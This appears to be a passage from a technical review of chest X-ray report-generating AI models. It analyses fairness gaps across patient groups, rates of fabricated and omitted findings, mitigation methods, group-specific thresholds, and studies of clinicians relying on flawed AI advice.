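R2Gen's reports scored higher for women than for men on both ROUGE and CheXpert. Patients under 65 and Black patients had higher ROUGE scores, while older patients and white patients usually had higher CheXpert scores. A hospital checking which age or racial group R2Gen served worse could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure it used.

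Chen and colleagues suggest that report length and the number of findings help explain the age gaps, but the differences they report are small. Older patients' reports averaged 62.9 words and 5.13 labels, against 60.2 words and 5.01 labels for younger patients. Assuming report lengths have a standard deviation of 25 words, the extra 2.7 words would lower ROUGE by about 0.02 standard deviations. In a test of 1,341 cases split evenly between the two age groups, a gap would normally have to be about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant. Length therefore probably explains little of the age gap, and the model may really have described older patients' X-rays less well.

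The paper also suggests that older patients' ROUGE scores were lower because the training data had fewer of them. But its counts and percentages disagree. The counts show 55,902 older and 46,336 younger patients, while the percentages show more younger patients than older ones.

### Gaps in larger models

*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compared larger models using GREEN, a language-model judge's score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, averaged 36 on MIMIC-CXR. The gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring groups was 17 points for age, 8 for race and 2 for sex.

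Some of the race gap is probably chance. The test data included only 51 reports on Hispanic patients and 77 on Asian patients, and the highest and lowest of five group averages will differ even if the model performs equally well for every group. If we again assume a standard deviation, this time 20 points for individual scores, chance alone would produce a gap of 4 or 5 points. The age gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but it could reflect differences in disease between age groups.

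To control for disease, Bhosale and colleagues matched each patient with a similar-looking patient from another group who had the same CheXpert labels. Matching should have made the gaps smaller, but LLaVA-Rad's gap between the sexes rose from 2.3 points to 21.6. This is probably because the matched figure averages the size of the difference within each pair and ignores its direction. Two men with the same labels would also have different scores, and if the standard deviation were 20 points, their scores would differ by about 23 points on average. Without a comparison between matched patients of the same sex, the 21.6-point gap provides almost no evidence about bias.

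The study's main fairness measure divides a model's average score by one plus the gap between groups, so it can give a higher fairness score to a model that does poorly for everyone. On race, Qwen2.5-7B gets 5.6 and LLaVA-Rad gets 4.0, although Qwen scores lower for every racial group. Qwen's average and gap imply that its best-served group scores no more than 18, while LLaVA-Rad's worst-served group scores at least 27.

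### UniRG-CXR's subgroup test

Liu and colleagues compared UniRG-CXR's scores between patient groups in 12 ways and found no statistically significant difference. They used the inverse of RadCliQ, so a higher score is better. These are the three main comparisons and the one with the largest gap:

| Comparison | Scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.01 and 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Under 60 and 60 or over | 0.99 and 1.03 | 0.04 |
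| White and non-white patients | 1.06 and 0.96 | 0.10 |
| White and non-white women | 1.13 and 0.92 | 0.22 |

The paper concludes that the model is "robust and fair across demographic subgroups", a much stronger claim than a test on only 200 studies supports. Because a gap of 0.22 was not significant, its standard error must be at least 0.11. If the true gap among women were 0.22, the test would miss it at least half the time. It would have an 80% chance of detecting only a gap of 0.31 or more.

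UniRG-CXR's lead over the older model MAIRA-2 on MIMIC-CXR was 0.25, so the test could easily miss a racial gap among women that large. The near-equal scores for women and men are more reassuring, but the scores are based on matching text, and the two groups' reports could still contain different mixtures of fabrications and omissions.

### Radiologists' ratings of MAIRA-X

In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists to judge reports generated by MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, for 600 patients' chest X-rays. Half the patients came from a set chosen to resemble normal hospital use, and half from a harder set in which every patient had a line or tube, such as a catheter.

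Nine radiologists rated the reports, three to each report, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They gave a score of 1 for a critical error, 2 for only minor errors and 3 for no errors. Critical errors appeared in 4.6% of ratings of the model's reports and 3.0% of ratings of the original reports. The table gives the p-values for differences in scores between patient groups.

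| Patient characteristic | MAIRA-X reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.002 | 0.81 |
| Race | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Age | 0.0003 | 0.000005 |
| Body-mass index | 0.012 | 0.77 |

Age mattered for both kinds of report, so some of the model's age gap probably comes from X-rays that are harder for anyone to read. The high p-value for race is weaker evidence of equality than it looks, because a study with few patients from minority groups could miss a large gap.

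The sex difference appeared only in the model's reports. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the harder set, which was 57.4% male, but that imbalance looks too small to explain it. If the other set were half male, 53% of the men and 46% of the women would be in the harder set. Even if acceptable reports were 20 percentage points less common there, the resulting gap between men and women would be only 1.5 points. The actual gap was probably about 6 points, judging from the p-value of 0.002 and the 1,800 ratings.

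The radiologists' reports covered the same patients and were also worse in the harder set, but they showed no difference between male and female patients. The men may have had more complicated tubes that made only the model's reports worse, or the model may read men's X-rays less accurately. The study did not directly test whether the sex gap was larger for the model than for the radiologists. If the analysis treated three ratings of one report as independent, the p-value is too low.

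### The closest counts of unsupported content

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (December 2025) comes closest to counting hallucinations by patient group. Three radiologists in Seoul rated reports on 478 emergency patients, written by five models and by the radiologists who originally read the X-rays. They recorded serious errors and, separately, content that nobody could have derived from a single frontal X-ray, such as a measurement or a comparison with an earlier film. The table gives the percentage of ratings that recorded each problem.

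| Report writer | Serious error, men / women | Serious error, under 65 / 65 and over | Unsupported content, men / women | Unsupported content, under 65 / 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.4 / 14.8 | 9.3 / 17.7 | 0.1 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 |
| AIRead | 5.6 / 4.9 | 4.8 / 5.7 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Lingshu | 42.9 / 43.0 | 37.4 / 47.5 | 6.9 / 17.1 | 9.2 / 12.5 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.2 / 25.0 | 17.0 / 30.7 | 19.3 / 14.7 | 13.0 / 21.0 |
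| MedGemma | 17.1 / 16.3 | 13.9 / 19.2 | 5.0 / 6.0 | 2.7 / 7.6 |
| MedVersa | 24.7 / 27.6 | 20.9 / 29.9 | 11.5 / 13.5 | 11.6 / 12.8 |

Serious errors were about equally common in men and women for every model. They were more common in older patients, but the radiologists' own rate nearly doubled with age too, so a comparison without human reports would have exaggerated the models' bias. AIRead's rate barely changed with age, which suggests that a large age gap is avoidable. (Two of the study's authors own shares in the company that makes AIRead, though a colleague without ties to it controlled the data and the analysis.)

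Lingshu's reports contained unsupported content more than twice as often for women as for men. The study did not test this difference for statistical significance, but it is unlikely to be chance. The p-value is about 0.001 even if the three ratings of each report are counted as one. The study does not explain the difference. MAIRA-2's reports contained unsupported content more often for men, but that difference could easily be chance, so there is no sign that models generally hallucinate more about women.

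These figures don't measure how often the models invented disease. When Lingshu reported a breathing tube that a 66-year-old woman did not have, the study classed the error as a false positive, not a hallucination. Its figures for serious errors combine false positives with missed findings.

Vohra counted invented diagnoses by patient group, but only when the image was missing. GPT-5.4 diagnosed a disease despite the missing chest X-ray in 64% of requests from patients described as Black, 55% from those described as white and 34% from those described as brown. Because there was no X-ray, all the diagnoses were fabricated, and Vohra could count them without reference labels. The result can't be extended to ordinary reports, because the model had no X-ray to read and the prompts stated the patient's race.

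### A study that would settle the question

An easy first step would be to reanalyse existing data. The radiologists who checked UniRG-CXR's drafts against the images found an average of 0.29 clinically significant false findings and 0.88 significant omissions per report, but Liu and colleagues did not split these counts by patient group. Sharma and colleagues' radiologists also marked omissions separately from errors in existing sentences. Both samples are probably too small to detect modest gaps between groups, but they could reveal large ones.

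A full study would have several radiologists list the findings in each X-ray before seeing any report. For each finding, the researchers would divide the number of fabrications by the number of patients without the finding, and the number of omissions by the number of patients with it, so that differences in disease rates between groups did not distort the comparison. They would compare patients of similar age whose X-rays were taken from the same view, and score the original radiologists' reports in the same way to show which gaps are specific to the model.

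The study would also have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose a model reports an effusion in 10% of effusion-free patients in one group and 15% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 680 effusion-free patients from each group. Comparing omissions of rare findings would require many more patients, because a model can omit a finding only in patients who have it.

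## Methods for reducing fabricated findings and group differences

Reducing fabrications is useful only if the model still reports the findings that are there. Counting omissions as well makes several published methods look less impressive.

### Training on pairs of reports

Preference training starts with two reports on the same image, one of which contains an unsupported statement. Direct preference optimization, the technique that researchers used in 2024 against invented comparisons with earlier films, gives the model this penalty for each pair:

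−log σ(β[(log p(good) − log p₀(good)) − (log p(bad) − log p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a whole report, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before training, both brackets are zero and the penalty is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises log p for the good report by 5 and lowers it for the bad one by 5, the penalty falls to 0.31. The finished model needs no more computation to run than the original.

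In the 2024 study, this training cut the number of lines with invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8 without lowering clinical accuracy scores. Invented comparisons are easy to identify from the text alone, because a model given one film has nothing to compare it with. To label an invented effusion, someone has to check the image or trust the radiologist's report. If the report leaves out an enlarged heart, a draft that correctly mentions it is labeled the "bad" example, and the model learns to omit a real finding.

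Developers can also train a model to decline when the image doesn't support an answer. Ahmed and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions about medical and other images:

| Request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image, model answered anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another field, model answered anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the right kind, model answered anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
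| Correct image, model refused | 2.6% | 14.8% |

If 100 of every 10,000 requests arrived with a blank image, the training would prevent about 74 unsupported answers and add about 1,200 needless refusals. That could still be worthwhile, since a refusal leads to a second look and an invented melanoma may lead to a biopsy. But if those 100 requests had the wrong image but of the right kind, the case closest to a mix-up between two patients, the training would prevent only 13 unsupported answers.

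### Contrasting outputs with and without the image

Other methods leave the model as it is and change how it picks words. In contrastive decoding, the model computes its raw scores for the next word twice, once with the image (ℓ₁) and once without it or with a degraded copy (ℓ₀). It then picks from

softmax((1 + α)ℓ₁ − αℓ₀)

Aranya and Desai's hallucination score used the same subtraction with α = 0.5. If the image changes the scores by e, so that ℓ₁ = ℓ₀ + e, the expression inside the softmax becomes ℓ₀ + (1 + α)e. The subtraction therefore increases the influence of the image without changing the weight of the language prior.

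Suppose a model has written "There is a small left pleural" and, without the image, scores "effusion" 2 points higher than "thickening" as the next word. The image shows thickening and reduces that lead by 1.6 points. With ordinary decoding, "effusion" still leads by 0.4 points, which gives it a 60% probability against 40% for "thickening". With α = 1, the image's effect doubles to 3.2 points, so "thickening" leads by 1.2 and the probability of "effusion" falls to 23%.

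The same algebra shows that the method can make a fabrication more likely when the encoder is wrong. For example, if the encoder has mistaken a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, e favours "pneumothorax" and the contrast raises the probability of that word. The method also roughly doubles the computing for each word and needs the model's raw scores, which commercial services rarely provide in full.

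*MedHEval* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods that change a model's output without retraining it. VCD contrasts the model's output for the image with its output for a noisy copy, and M3ID contrasts it with the output for no image. PAI increases attention to the visual tokens. AVISC and DAMRO correct for visual tokens that receive too much attention, OPERA penalizes text that relies too heavily on a few earlier words, and DoLa contrasts the model's last layer with earlier ones. Each cell in the table gives the results for LLaVA-Med and then for its successor, LLaVA-Med-1.5. The last two columns come from reports on 490 chest X-rays.

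| Method | Correct answers about chest X-rays | Items in reports that the reference lacks | Reference items that reports mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% / 68.4% | 20.9% / 19.7% | 25.2% / 13.3% |
| VCD | 69.7% / 67.2% | 20.2% / 21.1% | 24.2% / 14.0% |
| M3ID | 69.1% / 66.7% | 20.7% / 18.2% | 22.9% / 10.7% |
| PAI | 72.6% / 73.1% | 27.3% / 24.1% | 29.5% / 7.8% |
| AVISC | 71.2% / 66.5% | 22.2% / 19.2% | 31.3% / 11.8% |
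| DAMRO | 70.0% / 65.4% | 19.3% / 18.3% | 31.2% / 14.9% |
| OPERA | 73.2% / 74.2% | 16.4% / 21.0% | 27.6% / 19.1% |
| DoLa | 72.3% / 71.4% | 24.3% / 23.9% | 29.0% / 6.3% |

No method improved results on every measure. Chang and colleagues single out PAI for its consistent gains, but those gains were in question answering. In report writing, PAI increased unsupported content for both models. M3ID slightly reduced unsupported content, but the reports also covered less of the reference. DAMRO was the only method to improve both report measures for both models, but it made LLaVA-Med-1.5 worse at answering questions.

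These differences are small compared with those between models. Without any of the seven methods, 6.9% of the items from CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays, were unsupported, and it mentioned 33.9% of the reference items. Replacing a weak model would have helped more than adjusting its word selection.

The methods were less effective at reducing errors of medical knowledge, and they largely failed when the model had to take the patient's history into account. Some made those errors more common. The algebra of the contrastive methods suggests a reason. Increasing the image's influence can't supply a missing fact, and it may lead the model to give the notes too little weight.

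### Similar cases and image regions

Retrieval adds reports from similar X-rays to the model's prompt. Software selects the stored X-rays whose encoder output is closest to that of the new one. If effusions appear in 10% of all reports but in six of the ten retrieved ones, the retrieved reports give the model a better starting guess than the overall rate does.

Retrieved reports from similar cases describe other patients, so they offer only a guess about the current patient's findings. A retrieved report may mention a nodule that this patient doesn't have, and models readily follow text in the prompt. Retrieval could also increase omissions of rare findings, because a patient's rib fracture may be absent from all the retrieved reports. A fair test would therefore count fabrications and omissions separately for common and rare findings.

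Some models link each finding to a location in the image. MAIRA-2 can output a sentence with the coordinates of a box, so a clinician who reads "right upper lobe nodule" can look directly at that spot. Training such a model requires images with the findings marked. The box makes an error easier to find but doesn't prevent it, since a model can draw a box around a plausible part of the lung for a nodule that isn't there. A sentence such as "no pneumothorax" has no obvious place for a box, and an omitted finding has no box to check.

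### Combining six models

Wang and Li had their six models vote on each of the 12 findings. They tried simple vote counts and two weighted schemes. One gave more weight to models whose stated confidence was closer to their accuracy, and the other weighted each model by its record on that finding.

| Rule for reporting a finding | Absent findings reported | Present findings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model mentions it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
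| At least two models | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three models | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four models | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Weighted by confidence accuracy | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Weighted by record on each finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |
| Average single model (calculated) | 9.0% | 55.7% |

The study's headline result is an 84.8% cut in fabrication, from 32.9% to 5.0%, but omissions rose from 12.4% to 51.9%. The baseline is also a rule that no hospital is likely to use, since it reports every finding that appears in any of six models' outputs.

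The headline result overstates both the benefit and the drawback, and the last row gives a more useful comparison. It averages the error rates over all six vote thresholds, which gives the average model's error rates because a finding reported by three of the six models passes three of the six thresholds. Compared with that average, the best scheme for avoiding fabrications cut them by 44% and slightly reduced omissions. Weighting by confidence accuracy barely changed the fabrication rate but lowered omissions from 56% to 36%.

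Voting works less well when models make the same mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT correlated at 0.82, so a vote from one added little to a vote from the other. Running six models also costs about six times as much as running one, although a set of three (BiomedCLIP, Gemini 3 Flash and InternVL2) did almost as well as all six. A hospital would still want to compare the vote with the best single model, which may be much better than the average model.

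### Asking for less

Wang and Li's easiest remedy is to replace an open request with a yes/no question about one finding. For the five models that write text, this lowered the share of outputs with an error by 18 to 75 percentage points, with an average of 55.

The whole gain could come from shorter outputs having fewer chances to contain an error. If a model has an independent 16% chance of being wrong about each of 12 findings, 88% of its reports on all 12 will contain an error, compared with 16% of its answers about a single finding, even though it reads the X-ray equally well in both cases. GPT-5.1's error rate fell less, from 87% to 30%. This may be because most of the yes/no questions were about findings that were present, and the models missed present findings far more often than they invented absent ones.

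Asking 12 yes/no questions to cover the whole X-ray would bring back many of the errors. A narrow question suits a doctor who needs to know one thing, such as whether a new catheter has caused a pneumothorax, but only if the model does clearly better than guessing, which Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT do not.

Wang and Li also propose having a person review long outputs. A limit of 745 characters would flag 69% of the outputs with errors and 11% of those without, but this difference is partly because the limit separates yes/no answers from open replies. Among descriptions of findings alone, length predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.65.

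### Checking each phrase

A report can contain nine correct statements and one invention, so a single risk score for the whole text is of limited use. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, instead check a finished report phrase by phrase. Their method, CLEAR, has five steps:

1. Software splits the report into short statements that a reader could check against the image.
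2. MAIRA-2 proposes the region that each statement refers to. If it finds none, CLEAR uses the whole image.
3. CLEAR blurs that region and asks the original model for a new report.
4. It measures whether the statement survives in the new report, and how well the statement matches the image before and after blurring.
5. A small trained model converts these measurements into a risk between 0 and 1.

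If the model still reports "small left pleural effusion" after the base of the left lung is blurred, it was probably not relying on that region. This check works on any model that accepts an image, but it is slow because checking a report with ten statements requires generating at least ten more reports.

On MedGemma's MIMIC-CXR reports, CLEAR had an AUROC of 0.80 for distinguishing unsupported phrases from supported ones, compared with 0.77 for the best earlier detector. The study's headline figure of 0.90 is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high for any detector when most phrases are unsupported. On one of the other test sets, a measure of MedGemma's confidence had an AUPRC of 0.78 even though it ranked phrases slightly worse than chance.

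The labels are also a weakness. Two language models produced them by comparing the phrases with reference text, and the researchers kept only the phrases on which both models agreed, which probably removed many hard cases. A smaller test is more convincing, in which two clinicians reviewed 100 supported statements and 100 altered copies, for example with left and right swapped. CLEAR had an AUROC of 0.80 on statements from reports and 0.82 on statements from answers to questions.

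Negative and normal statements appeared in 80% of CLEAR's false alarms and 87% of its misses. Such statements are also very common in chest reports, so these shares don't prove that they are harder to check. It is plausible that they are, because blurring a healthy region may not change "no pneumothorax" even if the model examined the region properly.

CLEAR can catch a missed finding if the report explicitly denies it. In one example, it gave a high risk of 0.77 to a statement that there was no effusion, although the radiologist had described small effusions on both sides. If the model had not mentioned the effusions, CLEAR would have had no phrase to check. CLEAR also doesn't correct the report, so someone still has to decide what to do with each flagged phrase.

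### Comparing with an image-free answer

A system can also check for mirages while it is running, by asking the same question without the image. AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026) describes such a system for electrocardiograms, heart ultrasounds and heart MRI scans, with three specialist models and a coordinating program. The coordinator rephrases each question three times and compares the specialist's answers, then sends the question without the image. If the answers to the rephrased questions disagree, or if the answer without the image is similar to those with it and equally confident, the system lowers its confidence score. When the score is low, the system refuses to answer or gives a warning.

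This approach takes at least four requests, while an ordinary system makes one. Asadi and colleagues, some of whom also developed MARCUS, report that it brought the mirage rate to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy, although the specialist models still produced mirages on their own. For comparison, AshleyLab reports mirage rates of about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think.

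If the image is really missing, the procedure almost guarantees a rate near zero, because the "with image" and "without image" requests are identical and their answers will usually match and trigger the warning. Software could catch this case more simply by checking that a file had arrived. A harder test would use another patient's scan, so that the two requests differ.

Comparing a model's answers with and without the image can also penalize correct answers, such as "no pneumothorax", that a good model would give in both cases. It can also miss fabrications, because a model that mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax changes its answer when it receives the image. The comparison therefore helps guard against answers that ignore the image, but other methods are needed for answers that misread it.

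### Rebalancing the data and training on hard cases

None of these methods is designed to make errors more equal between patient groups. The simplest way to try is to train on equal numbers of patients from each group. Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders on 5,576 X-rays from each of five race categories, but this did not close the gaps in false positive rate. The gaps also persisted when they removed words for race, sex and age from the training reports, or added a sentence stating all three.

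This result is good evidence against rebalancing the encoder's training data, but not against rebalancing in general, because the researchers still trained the final classifiers on data that had not been rebalanced. Making groups equal in size also doesn't equalize their disease rates, so a classifier can still learn that a finding is rarer in one group. Removing that signal would require equalizing disease rates too, which would make the model's probabilities wrong for the hospital's actual patients.

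Chen and colleagues added male cases to R2Gen's training data to match the number of female cases, but the gap between the sexes remained. The data had 50,273 men and 51,965 women, so matching the numbers meant adding only about 3% more male cases. The result is almost no evidence of how rebalancing works when one group is much smaller.

Their main method trains on the hardest cases and doesn't use group labels. For each batch, the model computes two penalties per case. One is the usual penalty for giving the radiologist's words a low probability. For the other, the model scores several candidate reports that the researchers have already ranked by quality, and it incurs a penalty when a better candidate doesn't score sufficiently higher than the next one:

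ranking penalty = Σ max(0, Δᵢ − score(Cᵢ) + score(Cᵢ₊₁))

C₁ is the best candidate and Δᵢ is the required margin. The model then learns only from the cases with the highest combined penalty. If the model does worse on one group, more of those cases will come from that group.

Chen and colleagues report that the average gap between groups fell by 35%, while accuracy usually changed by less than 2%. They describe the gap as the difference between the groups' scores, but their printed formula averages the absolute differences between individual patients' scores. If they used that formula, the gap could have shrunk because scores became more uniform overall, even if the difference between group averages stayed the same. ROUGE and CheXpert scores can also differ between groups for reasons other than accuracy.

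Some cases are hard because the report contains information that the image does not. For example, a report that compares the X-ray with an earlier film is difficult to predict from one image, so this method may select it more often and teach the model to invent comparisons.

### A separate threshold for each group

When a model ranks patients equally well in two groups but gives one group higher scores, a hospital can set a separate threshold for each group without retraining the model. The hospital needs local cases with reliable labels and a record of each patient's group. For each group, it finds the threshold that gives the sensitivity it wants and applies it to new patients from that group.

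The invented effusion scores from earlier illustrate the options. In group A, scores averaged 0 without an effusion and 2 with one. In group B, they averaged 0.5 without an effusion and 2.5 with one.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | A: sensitivity, false positive rate | B: sensitivity, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84%, 16% | 93%, 31% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 84%, 16% | 84%, 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 93%, 31% | 93%, 31% |
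| 0.5 | 0.5 | 93%, 31% | 98%, 50% |

Either raising group B's threshold or lowering group A's can equalize their error rates, but the two changes have opposite effects on patients. If 23% of group B have an effusion, raising its threshold prevents about 115 false alarms per 1,000 patients but misses about 21 more effusions. If 10% of group A have one, lowering its threshold finds about nine more effusions per 1,000 patients but causes about 135 more false alarms. Since both changes equalize error rates, which is better depends on how much harm a missed effusion does compared with an unnecessary scan. Lowering the threshold for everyone would find more of group A's effusions without using group labels, but it would give half of group B's healthy patients a false alarm.

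Thresholds are unreliable when they are set using small groups. If a hospital has 25 patients in a group with the finding and sets a threshold for 80% sensitivity, the true sensitivity will typically differ from that target by about 8 percentage points by chance. With 400 such patients, the difference would be about 2 points. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test whether separate thresholds for each group closed the gaps they found.

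### Objections to using race

If a model uses separate thresholds by race, two patients with the same score can receive different results. Hospitals also record race inconsistently, and the categories fit some patients badly or not at all. Until 2021, the standard US equation for kidney function also adjusted for race. It gave Black patients a higher estimate from the same blood test, which could delay a referral or a place on the transplant list. Kidney specialists then adopted an equation without race.

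A US federal rule finalized in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act prohibits covered healthcare providers from discriminating through tools that support care decisions. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but the rule does not ban such tools outright. European data protection law allows hospitals to process data on ethnic origin only on specific grounds.

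Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that a shared threshold isn't neutral if it misses more disease in one group. They can also argue that separate thresholds differ from the old kidney equation because they correct a measured error in a model and don't rely on an assumed biological difference between patients.

Whether that reply works depends on why the scores differ. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate and group B's scores are higher only because effusions are more common there, at 23% against 10%. A score of 1, the shared threshold, then corresponds to a 10% chance of an effusion in either group. Raising B's threshold to 1.5 would flag its patients only when their chance reaches 23%. It would be hard to defend this to a group B patient who has a 20% chance and goes unflagged while a group A patient with an 11% chance is flagged.

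If one group's scores are higher because of the X-ray view or faulty labels, the same score means a lower chance of disease in that group than in others, and a higher threshold for that group corrects the error. Adjusting for the cause directly is still better where possible, as Lotter did by setting a threshold for each X-ray view. A hospital should therefore check how often patients with the same score have the disease in each group before it sets separate thresholds.

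### Corrections at a new hospital

A correction fitted to one hospital's scores may not suit another hospital, where different machines, more portable X-rays or different disease rates can shift the scores. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, the same models and thresholds produced a median race gap in false positive rate of 12 percentage points in Boston but 6 at Stanford. If the same group had the higher rate at both hospitals, a correction that removed 12 points would reverse the gap at Stanford.

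Pooling data from several hospitals doesn't solve the problem. In one pooled dataset, a pneumothorax classifier gave false alarms for 34% of X-rays from Asian patients without a pneumothorax and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so thresholds fitted to these figures would partly correct for differences between hospitals.

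Corrections made during training can also fail on data from other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had closed an age gap in missed enlarged hearts, but they found that models made fair on their original data were not consistently fair on data from elsewhere. Models whose features contained less information about patients' demographic groups tended to stay fairer than those chosen for the smallest gap at the original hospital. There is therefore reason to test a model on local patients even when its developer reports fair results, and a hospital that adjusts its thresholds will need to repeat the test when its scanners, patients or software change.

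## What happens when clinicians and patients rely on the output

Even a hospital that tests its model on local patients will get some wrong drafts, and it relies on clinicians to catch them before signing. For the invented pneumothorax in the 70-year-old's draft to cause harm, the radiologist has to leave it in, another doctor has to act on it, perhaps by inserting a chest tube, and the tube has to injure the patient. An omission does its harm through treatment that never starts. In both cases, the risk is a product of four shares:

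risk of injury = drafts with the error × errors accepted × accepted errors that affect care × those effects that injure

With invented figures of 10%, 30%, 20% and 5%, three drafts in 10,000 would lead to an injury.

Many studies have measured how often drafts contain errors. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* reported rates of unsupported content alone ranging from 0.3% of ratings for AIRead to 17.4% for MAIRA-2. Several experiments have measured how often clinicians accept wrong advice, but the advice was mostly scores or marks on an image rather than written drafts. Much less is known about the effect on care, and none of the studies described below measured injuries.

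Many fabricated findings would do little harm even if a radiologist accepted them. Corbière and colleagues planted errors in CT reports and intended every one to be clinically significant, but radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations they found as insignificant. The share was 83% in the reports with the fewest planted errors and 65% in those with the most. A count of fabrications can therefore overstate the danger, although radiologists often disagree about which errors are significant.

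### Clinicians given biased advice

A randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether clinicians accept wrong advice from a model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases with chest X-rays of patients in acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without help, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One of the biased models favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

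Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without help. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. The loss was about four times the gain, so a model that behaved like the biased one for a fifth of patients and like the ordinary one for the rest would not improve accuracy overall.

About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that these explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even with the explanations, clinicians using the biased model were only 63.9% accurate. The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, with a plausible range from a further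 loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave more than a third of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that researchers concluded clinicians may not be able to safeguard against flawed AI. An editorial accompanying the study warned that the time pressure of ordinary work would probably make the errors worse. However, a clinician at the bedside can re-examine the patient or order another test, which nobody could do with a written case.

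### When the software misses something

In another 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. The researchers wrote suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

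Two later experiments tested what happens when software fails to mark an abnormality. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues tested radiologists on 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes that software draws around suspected abnormalities. The table shows how often the readers were right.

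| Experiment | Type of wrong advice | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour, all clinicians | Biased prediction | 73% (no advice) | 62% |
| Dratsch, least experienced | Wrong rating | 80% (correct advice) | 20% |
| Dratsch, most experienced | Wrong rating | 82% (correct advice) | 46% |
| Taib | Missed cancer | 71% (no advice) | 39% |
| Eye tracking, reader 1 | Missing box | 58% (no boxes) | 67% |
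| Eye tracking, reader 2 | Missing box | 67% (no boxes) | 17% |
| Eye tracking, reader 3 | Missing box | 42% (no boxes) | 58% |

The largest drops in accuracy, in Dratsch and colleagues' study, overstate the harm of wrong advice because they are measured against cases where the advice was correct. The 80% accuracy in those cases already includes the help that good advice gave. The radiologists did no readings without advice, so nobody can tell how far the wrong ratings pushed accuracy below what they would have achieved alone. The study is better evidence that experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong advice.

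Taib and colleagues did compare radiologists working with and without AI, and their result is the most worrying for draft reports. Radiologists working alone found roughly ten of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, but only five or six when they used the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also searched the images slightly less with the AI, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. That small change seems unlikely to explain all the additional missed cancers, so some radiologists probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

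The chest X-ray study suggests that averages can hide large differences between readers. Reader 2, who had agreed with 99% of the software's correct boxes, did far worse when a box was missing, falling from about eight correct answers to two. The other two readers did slightly better. Only about 12 images had a missing box, so the small improvements mean little, but Reader 2's decline is harder to dismiss.

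### When the software marks something that isn't there

In Taib and colleagues' experiment, false marks were less harmful than missing ones. On 14 mammograms where the AI had wrongly flagged a cancer, radiologists correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without. Hall takes this as a sign that radiologists are suitably sceptical of the AI's flags. But even with the AI, they raised false alarms in about six in ten of these cases. The images must have looked suspicious to people as well as to the software, so these cases may not be a good guide to how radiologists would treat a finding with no basis in the image.

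*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect when nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without commercial software. In half of the scans, the software falsely marked at least one aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. These marks made the radiologists more suspicious that an aneurysm was present, and the less experienced ones recommended more intensive follow-up.

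That result connects an accepted error to a patient's care, which few experiments do. Extra scans cost money and cause worry, and a follow-up scan may reveal something else that leads to more tests. The follow-up scan could also correct the original mistake, so a recommendation for one does not by itself show that the patient was injured.

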